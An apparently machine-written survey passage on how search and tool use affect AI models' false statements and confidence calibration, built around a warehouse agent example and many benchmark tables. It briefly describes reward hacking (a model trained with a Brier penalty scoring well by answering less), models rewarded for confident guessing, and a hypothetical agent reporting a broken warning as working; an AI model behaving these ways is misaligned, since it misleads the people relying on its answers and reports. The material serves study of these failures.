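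Their refusal matters most when something goes wrong and somebody has to pay. It matters less for whether an agent's beliefs are answerable to the world, meaning that they are right or wrong depending on how things are and are open to revision. The shared use of "in stock" can determine what makes a belief about stock correct, at least if the agent's words have their ordinary meaning, and the tests check whether the agent revises its beliefs. An agent that passed them across a wide range of cases would have answerable beliefs in this limited sense, even though the company would still have to compensate the customer.

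## Do models make fewer false statements when they can look things up?

Models usually make fewer false statements when they can search, and far fewer when the question has a short, published answer. The improvement is smaller for long answers on specialised subjects, and in a few tests there is none. The measured improvement also depends on whether a test checks claims against the facts or against their sources, because a source may be wrong or may not support a true claim.

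### What counts as an error?

Suppose the warehouse manager asks for the weight of the heaviest door that part 4471 can hold. The true limit is 40 kg. The agent searches the web and answers with a figure and a link to the manufacturer's catalogue.

| The agent says | The linked page says | Is the claim true? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 40 kg | No | No |
| 40 kg | Nothing about weight | Yes | No |
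| 400 kg | 400 kg, a misprint | No | Yes |

The agent that repeats the misprint gives the most dangerous of the three answers, even though it reports its source accurately. The answer with the useless link is true and does no harm today, but the manager can't use the link to check it.

SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, compares each answer with one agreed answer. It would count 60 kg and 400 kg as errors and ignore the links. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. It would count 60 kg and the unsupported 40 kg as errors but accept the misprinted 400 kg. So two tests can both report a "hallucination rate" while measuring rather different things.

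### The same model with search on and off

GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's 2025 model, got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong without web access, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. It presumably declined to answer the rest. With search, it got 95.1% right, Fan and colleagues report, so it was wrong on at most about 5%. They add that roughly 3% of the test's reference answers may be faulty, which leaves little room to improve.

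Long answers contain many claims, so graders check each claim separately. Two OpenAI charts that accompany the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) give hallucination rates measured this way on FActScore, a test in which models write biographies. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the rate is 3.7% for GPT-5-thinking and 24.2% for the older o3. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the rates fall to 1.0% and 5.7%. Search lowered o3's rate by more percentage points because o3 had more errors to remove. On LongFact, where models write long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5-thinking's rate was only about 1% even without search.

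HalluHard is a much harder test, for which Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. They told the models being tested to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge opened those sources, including PDFs, and checked a sample of up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. For programming, it instead flagged any answer that used a package or function that doesn't exist.

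| Test | What counts as an error | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | A wrong answer | GPT-5-thinking | 40% | At most 5% |
| FActScore | A claim rated as a hallucination | GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| FActScore | A claim rated as a hallucination | o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| HalluHard | A claim with a missing or unsupportive source, or code that uses something nonexistent | GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
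| HalluHard | The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Without search, a model has to produce its citations from memory, and it may attach the wrong paper to a true claim. So the 60% HalluHard figure for Claude Opus 4.5 without search doesn't mean that 60% of its claims are false. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations, and it's hard to tell how much comes from fewer false claims.

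The programming questions avoid this problem, since a function either exists or doesn't. Search halved the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's programming answers with such errors, from 32.2% to 15.8%, but the share for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking's share on legal questions also rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

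### What about the newest models?

All of these models are now at least a generation old, and the September 2026 system cards don't include the same comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It finds substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't separate answers that used search from those that didn't. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal benchmark. These rates are probably weak evidence about errors on matters such as door hinges, because the benchmark appears among the alignment results and the roughly threefold gap matches what OpenAI reports about the models' misleading claims about their own capabilities.

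Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a factual test in which the model had no search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested Google's models both with and without search, but on different questions, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of searching. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the questions to answer from memory and 83.8% on the questions to answer with search. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.2% and 63.9%. The newer model therefore gained 13 points on the memory questions and 20 on the search questions, which suggests that newer models know more and have also become better at using what they find.

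Search should still matter for late-2026 models, however well they recall their training data. Mythos 5.1's training data end in June 2026, so they can't include a price change from that October. But the error rates measured on older models are probably too high for current ones. Even without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on HalluHard was 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### Errors that remain with the source at hand

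Lawyers encountered models' false statements early, because companies sold them research tools that drew on real legal databases and were supposed to prevent most such errors. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) reports a 2024 test of three of these tools on over 200 legal queries. It counts a response as a hallucination if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the databases.

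In one of their examples, a tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case was real and did contain the test, so the tool had accurately reported an outdated source. To avoid the error, it would have had to find the later decision and treat *Casey* as overruled.

The Stanford results no longer describe the current products, but the questions are still hard. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from the Stanford study. Even when GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 used search, about a third of each model's legal claims failed their check. This rate isn't directly comparable with the Stanford figures, because the Stanford team judged whole responses and Fan and colleagues judged single claims.

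The results for research questions show that citations remain a problem. A cited paper may not exist, the citation may give the wrong details, or the paper may be real but not contain what the model attributes to it.

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Content the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
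| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, models almost stopped inventing papers, but they still often misreported real ones. One model cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper stresses that the answers shouldn't change over time. Fan and colleagues think such errors happen partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT-5.2-thinking tended to find research papers, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which it could read. If this explanation is right, a tool that could open PDFs would remove many of these errors without any change to the model. But a model that has seen only a title and abstract could also limit its claims to what the abstract supports.

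The automated judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supports a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. These mistakes could shift the rates by several points, but they couldn't explain the gap between 51.6% and 6.4%.

News is harder in another way, because yesterday's correct answer may be wrong today. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The 45% includes answers that were true but badly sourced or lacking context, so it is higher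 than the share with false statements. The study didn't test the assistants without web access, so it can't show whether search helped.

Ordinary questions seem to produce fewer errors than these legal, research and news questions. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The figures for o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response against o3's 7.7, so it didn't reduce errors by saying much less. Its error rate on real traffic was over four times its rate for biographies with browsing, which is a reason not to treat any single benchmark result as a model's error rate.

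### When memory and source disagree

A model with a search tool can answer from the page it has just read or from what it learned in training. The two often agree. To see what happens when they don't, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built a test called *ClashEval*. They first asked six models, including GPT-4o, more than 1,200 questions without any document and recorded the answers. The questions covered six areas, including drug dosages and Olympic records. The researchers then asked the same questions with a document that contained the answer, but in many cases they had changed that answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes to something absurd.

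Models that had answered correctly from memory switched to the false answer more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to adopt an altered figure the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt it when they had assigned a low probability to their original answer. A sensible person would behave in roughly the same way, but this offers the least protection against plausible errors, where a person might need it most. For example, a model may reject a dose a hundred times too large but accept one that is 50% too large.

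The 60% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it comes from a test in which researchers had planted the errors. Suppose an agent's memory conflicts with a source on 100 ordinary questions, and the source is right on 90 and the memory on the other ten. The agent would get 90 right by always deferring to the source, but only ten by always trusting its memory. Deferring works well when sources are much more reliable than memory. It becomes dangerous when someone has tampered with the source, or when the agent was already right about something that many websites get wrong.

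Models can also make the reverse mistake and keep a remembered answer when the source is correct. A model that learned constitutional law before 2022 might read the decision that overruled *Casey* and still apply the undue burden test. In *ClashEval*, models did this much less often than they deferred to an incorrect source, but those questions were short and the answers were easy to find. A long document gives a model more chances to fall back on memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a test of how closely an answer follows a document that the user supplies. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on it, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, although it did much better on the memory questions. The score doesn't show why any particular answer failed, and a model can misread a document without remembering anything that conflicts with it. But the result suggests that knowing more doesn't make a model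 follow a document more closely.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 includes a measure of how often a model invents or seriously misrepresents the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 scored significantly better on this measure than earlier Claude models. The measure covers misreporting from any cause, so the result is at best indirect evidence that the model follows a correct source when it conflicts with its memory.

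A model can also rely on its own earlier answers instead of a source. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The model may cite an invented reference again because nothing in the conversation marks it as invented. For the citation-based subjects, error rates rose as conversations went on.

One response is to suppress what a model recalls so that its output rests on the evidence it receives, as *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes. This would suit the stock lookup, where memory has nothing to contribute. It would work badly for the load rating, because an agent that knew nothing about hinges would have no reason to doubt that one could hold 400 kg.

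### Copying a page and being corrected by the world

Suppose the manager asks for the length in millimetres of a hinge that is exactly ten inches long. Without looking it up, the model would have answered 254, because an inch is 25.4 mm. But it finds a supplier's page that gives the length as 245, and changes its answer to match. The model has responded to new information, as answerability seems to require, but it has replaced a true belief with a false one even though the hinge has not changed.

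If an agent always accepts the figure on a web page for a hinge's length, its answer changes when someone edits the page, but not when someone replaces the hinge with a longer one and leaves the page alone. The actual hinge can correct the agent's answer only through the page, to the extent that whoever wrote the page measured the hinge properly and keeps the figure up to date. Search lowers error rates because many pages are accurate and current, so the credit belongs largely to the people who maintain them.

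This also exposes a weakness in one of the tests drawn from the inferentialist account, which checks whether an agent reports 87 when the lookup returns 87. An agent that repeated every result would pass, but it would also do exactly what *ClashEval* warns about. Repeating the result is usually right for a stock count, since the agent has no other information about the shelf. But it can check the hinge's length against its memory that an inch is 25.4 mm, which comes from many texts that are mostly independent of the supplier's typist. An agent that treated the page as evidence would notice the conflict, see that someone had probably swapped two digits, and either say so or ask the storeman to measure the hinge.

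Keeping to memory isn't better in itself. If the manufacturer had shortened the hinge to 245 mm and still sold it as a ten-inch model, the agent that kept to 254 would be wrong, and a measurement should change its answer. An agent that the world can correct is one that gives up its remembered answer more readily when the evidence against it is better. The *ClashEval* models did this to a degree, since they were less likely to adopt absurd figures than slightly wrong ones.

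### Does grading teach models to guess?

When a search doesn't find an answer, the model has to decide whether to say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers have been teaching models to guess rather than admit they don't know.

They start with pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. To explain such errors, they compare writing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any model can do the easier task after a fashion, by classing a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often this classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid and false statements,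 the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of plausible-sounding statements that are valid, $|E|$ is the number that are false, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore mostly generate wrong ones, unless it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues also show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

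A model with a search tool can look up a birthday, so this part of the argument applies mainly to models answering from memory. The part about grading applies with or without search. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. On a test that gives no credit, an agent with a 10% chance of guessing the load rating scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. A developer who picks models by their scores will tend to pick the ones that guess.

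Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the 10% guess is worth 0.1 − 8.1 = −8 points.

The SimpleQA results without search fit this argument. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and the later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, even though it makes almost three times as many errors. With one point off for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, the scores are −51 and −4. Developers can still resist the incentive to guess, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained about half the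 time and lost two points of accuracy as a result.

Guessing is still a problem in 2026. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without search and scored it by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting abstentions as zero, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would have ranked higher on accuracy alone. Anthropic also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

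GPT-5-thinking's error rate on SimpleQA fell from 40% to at most 5% when it could search, although the grading stayed the same. This limits how much the grading argument can explain. Most of the model's wrong answers without search came from a lack of information, whatever had taught it to guess instead of abstaining. This is compatible with the view of Kalai and colleagues, who agree that search reduces hallucination but claim that grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". If so, the effect of grading should show up in the errors that remain.

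HalluHard offers some support for that. Models described the contents of papers in detail when they probably hadn't been able to open them, which looks like guessing after a failed search. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. They suggest that models have learned a little about the real ones, so a guess has some chance of being right. But in the main test they had also told the models to support their claims with citations, which may have encouraged citations the models couldn't back up.

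None of these comparisons changes only the grading. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same search tool, rewarding both for right answers but penalising only one for wrong answers. The test would include questions whose answers aren't online. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the copies should do about equally well when the search succeeds, but the copy that was never penalised should guess far more often when the search fails.

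## Does using tools make a model's confidence more accurate?

Searching usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but the warehouse manager also needs to know which answers to double-check. Suppose the agent can't find a hinge's load rating and guesses. If it reports 20% confidence, the manager will ring the manufacturer, but if it reports 95%, somebody may hang a 60 kg door on a hinge made for 40 kg. Whether tools make the agent's confidence more accurate depends on the tool, the model and how researchers measure confidence.

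### One small model, with search and with code

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, when it answered from memory, when it was given instructions for using a tool, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use the tool over several turns. For factual questions, the tool was a search engine, and the questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, where an answer depends on more than one page. For mathematics, the tool was a Python interpreter, and the problems came from AIME, an American competition, and MATH-500, a broader set.

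Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then mean confidence in wrong answers. The confidence figures cover only questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
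| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

With search, the model got far more questions right but became more confident in the answers it still got wrong. With code, it became less confident in its wrong answers.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool returns when something goes wrong. If a program contains a syntax error, the interpreter stops and returns an error message. A search engine nearly always returns a list of pages, whether or not any answer the question. A search for the load rating of part 4471 might bring up ten pages about hinges, several of which mention kilograms but none of which shows that 60 kg is wrong. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model mistakes this overlap in wording for support and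 treats searching as "due diligence".

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the model used search for trivia and code for mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on all three sets of problems, so some of its lost confidence may reflect a small model's difficulty writing Python. A cleaner test would offer both tools for the same questions, or deliberately return irrelevant pages and see whether confidence rises anyway. It would also help to ask a search agent for its confidence after each retrieval as well as after its final answer, a method *DualStake* (2026) describes.

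Search can also turn up good reasons to reject an answer, if the agent looks for them. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents by adding one plausible document that stated a wrong answer, while keeping the accurate records available. The agents didn't consistently check the records once they had that answer. By contrast, an agent sees an error message without having to look for it.

### Did search make calibration worse?

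It would be easy to conclude from the table that search damaged the model's calibration. But confidence in wrong answers leaves out the right answers, and search produced many more of those. Xuan and colleagues give no expected calibration error (ECE) for the model without tools, but their figures allow a rough estimate, since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If $a$ is accuracy, $w$ is mean confidence in wrong answers and $r$ is mean confidence in right ones, the gap is

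$$a\,r + (1-a)\,w - a$$

For Natural Questions without search, $a$ is 0.155 and $w$ is 0.879. If the model had no confidence in its right answers, the gap would be 0.743 − 0.155, or about 0.59. If it was as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, the gap would be 0.72. After search training, the ECE was 0.528, so the model's calibration on these questions probably improved, even though it became more confident in the answers it still got wrong. On HotpotQA, the gap without search would be about 0.67 if the model was equally confident in right and wrong answers. The ECE after training was 0.699, so there was little change.

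These estimates are inferences from the published figures. They assume that the questions the model got wrong in every set-up are typical of all the questions it got wrong without a tool. This may not be true, since the questions it got wrong in every set-up are probably harder than average.

Using code made the model less confident overall but did not help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. By the same method, the gap on AIME 2024 without a tool was about 0.85, and the trained code agent improved on this with an ECE of 0.692. But the agent still got fewer than one problem in five right while typically stating almost 90% confidence, and its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, in which case the interpreter gives no warning.

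### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary search training rewards a model for right answers and ignores its stated confidence. Building on a method by Damani and colleagues, Xuan and colleagues also rewarded accurate confidence. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ as the stated confidence, the simplest version subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - \lambda\,(q - c)^2$$

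With $\lambda = 1$, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99 points and a wrong one scores −0.81. The problem is that right and wrong answers both score 0 at 0% confidence. An agent can therefore give a wrong answer with 0% confidence and score as well as one that finds the right answer but also reports 0% confidence.

Even an agent with some chance of success has little incentive to try. Suppose it would be right 20% of the time after a careful search, and it states 20% confidence. Its expected score is 0.2 × 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.04 points. Giving up and stating 0% earns zero, so the search is worth only 0.04 points, compared with 0.2 under ordinary training.

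Xuan and colleagues' alternative is a reward that always puts right answers well above wrong ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least one point, and a wrong answer never earns more than zero. If both $\beta$s are 1, the agent with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 × 1.36 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.24 points, so the search is well worth doing.

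They tested the trained models on SimpleQA-verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions that played no part in the training. The results for the 3B model were:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
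| Separated reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The full Brier penalty produced almost perfect calibration but reduced the number of right answers by over a third. Xuan and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the developers wanted. A manager might still prefer that model for load ratings, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. For most purposes the separated reward looks better, since it cut ECE by about two-thirds with no loss of accuracy. The AUROC also rose, so the model did more than lower its confidence uniformly.

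When its two $\beta$s are equal, the separated reward is just the Brier version with a smaller $\lambda$, multiplied by a constant. For example, setting both to 1/2 gives the same incentives as $\lambda = 1/3$. That would explain why the last two rows of the table are so close. The important thing seems to be a clear margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers, whichever formula produces it.

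A better search engine reduced calibration error by almost as much as the new reward did. The models in the table searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When Xuan and colleagues connected the model trained only for right answers to live web search, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2% and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. They hadn't retrained it to be more careful. Its confidence was already high, and with better search more of its confident answers were correct.

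### Stronger agents and harder questions

The idea that search makes models overconfident comes in large part from BrowseComp, a 2025 test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions. On this test, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% when it answered from memory and 65% when it could search, and they report that the earlier BrowseComp results showed the same trend.

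But DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode what the model already knew. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that search lowered its mean confidence from about 82% to about 73%, a smaller drop than in its accuracy. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searched repeatedly where DeepSeek's product searched once, got 42.9% right with a calibration error of only 9%.

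The grading may also have exaggerated overconfidence. The grader was instructed to record 100% whenever a response gave no confidence figure, so a model that omitted it would look completely certain. *LoHoSearch* (2026), which uses the same calibration measure on questions that need even longer searches, found high calibration errors but warned that some models had left the figure out.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave agents a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and changed only the search engine, from one that matches words to one that matches meaning.

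| Model | Accuracy, word matching | Accuracy, meaning matching | Calibration error, word matching | Calibration error, meaning matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |

Better search improved both accuracy and calibration for most models, as live search did for the small Qwen model. OpenAI's o3 is an exception. Calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction, so it's unclear from the figures whether o3 became too confident or not confident enough.

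Newer models still make large calibration errors on hard questions. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BrowseComp*, gave agents 300 questions about Korea and up to ten searches for each. GPT-5.5 got 45.7% right, with a calibration error of 31.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was less accurate, at 30.0%, but better calibrated, with an error of 17.7%. Lee and colleagues didn't test the models without search, so we can't tell from their results whether search made calibration better or worse.

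A model's confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking its answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that when models stated 90–94% confidence on BrowseComp, they were right at most 53% of the time. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and answers above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average. A manager who can check only half of an agent's answers could sensibly start with the ones with the lowest stated confidence.

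Two models with the same tools can also differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked agents 41 questions about a folder of made-up financial documents, three times each. The agents could search the files and run Python. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or higher, with a mean of 98.5%, and got 82.9% right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence that high, with a mean of 94.5%, and got 94.8% of those right. Adding irrelevant documents made Fable 5 mildly overconfident and left GPT-5.6 Sol about as overconfident as before.

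Sánchez also gave the models an easy quiz about charts, on which GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right. Its confidence was accurate on these questions but stayed almost the same on the harder ones, so access to Python evidently didn't make it cautious. Its overconfidence was probably somewhat smaller than measured, though, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million".

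One recent comparison of the same models with and without search deserves little weight, because its figures can't all describe the same set of answers. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, reports that web access raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% on 783 factual questions but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.10 to 0.17, and attributes the increase to overconfidence. Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE of 0.17, since a model that was right 90.7% of the time and always claimed complete certainty would have an ECE of only 0.093. Kale also counts 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5% implies only 192.

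### Forecasts that events settle

An agent can usually look up a fact by finding a published answer, but it has to infer a forecast from evidence. For example, if the manager asks whether a strike at the hinge factory will end by Friday, the agent can search for evidence and make a forecast, which can be checked on Friday. Forecasting therefore tests whether search helps an agent judge how strong its evidence is.

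Search can make a model's confidence much more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it on live prediction markets. Without search, the system did worse than if it had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. This can happen only if it often leaned strongly towards the wrong outcome.

Current models gain less, but they gain consistently. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The agents could read only what had appeared before that date. Retrieval improved every model's Brier score. Opus 5.5, which had the best score without retrieval, improved from about 0.20 to about 0.18. It read less than one page per question, and the models that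 read the most pages gained the most. On the 54 questions that matched a prediction market, the leading agents did about as well as the market.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, or applied sound evidence to the wrong case. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without retrieval.

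Search can also make a forecaster better at distinguishing events that happen from events that don't, while making its calibration worse. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) measured both on 500 questions, using small models. About 15% of the events they asked about happened.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 33% | 0.183 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.343 | 0.722 |
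| Qwen, with news and a prompt designed to improve calibration | 39% | 0.242 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no retrieval | 42% | 0.270 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.325 | 0.750 |

News articles made both models slightly better at separating the two kinds of event, but also made them expect far too many events to happen. The more articles a model retrieved, the higher its forecast tended to be. A possible reason is that journalists write about a merger or a resignation when it seems possible, so a model that searches for news of one will usually find some. Ten articles about talks to end the strike show that talks are happening, but they may all repeat the same press release, and a model that counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be too confident.

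The prompt removed much of this error and improved AUROC without any change to the tool. Like the results from calibration training, this suggests that developers can reduce overconfidence after a search by prompting or training the model to assess how strongly its evidence supports its answer.

### A checker that can refuse

A proof checker can reject far more than a code interpreter can. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*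 (2026). Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing the step looks, so readers don't need to consider how confident the model was in a proof that Lean has accepted.

Lean's rejection of a proof is less informative than its acceptance. A gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, so an agent whose proof fails should lose confidence in that proof but not necessarily in the theorem. Someone also has to check that the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians intended.

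Lean also can't check facts that don't follow from axioms and definitions. It can confirm that 212 minus 12 is 200, but not that a driver took twelve hinges. The storeman has to check that by counting the hinges on the shelf, and he may miscount.

A physical result can also show that a claim is wrong. If a carpenter trusts the supplier's misprint and cuts a 245 mm recess, the 254 mm hinge won't fit. But the agent that passed on the figure will find out only if the carpenter or a sensor reports the problem, and it will then have to decide whether to believe the report.

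## Can agents tell whether their own actions have succeeded?

Suppose the agent writes the manager's low-stock warning to go off only when the count is exactly 50, instead of whenever it is below 50. The program runs without errors, so the agent reports that the warning is in place. The next order takes the stock from 55 to 45, and the warning doesn't go off.

Here the agent was wrong about something it had done itself. Confidence in a whole task covers a series of actions and their results, so it can be wrong in more ways than confidence in a single answer. But an agent can test a program it has just changed, which it can't do with a hinge's load rating.

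### Judging finished work by reading it

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs that change 107 lines on average. One agent attempted each repair, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. They made these estimates before the work, from only the task and the existing code; at three points during it; and afterwards, from the finished patch (the changes to the code). In one variant, the reviewing agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

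| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success, after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

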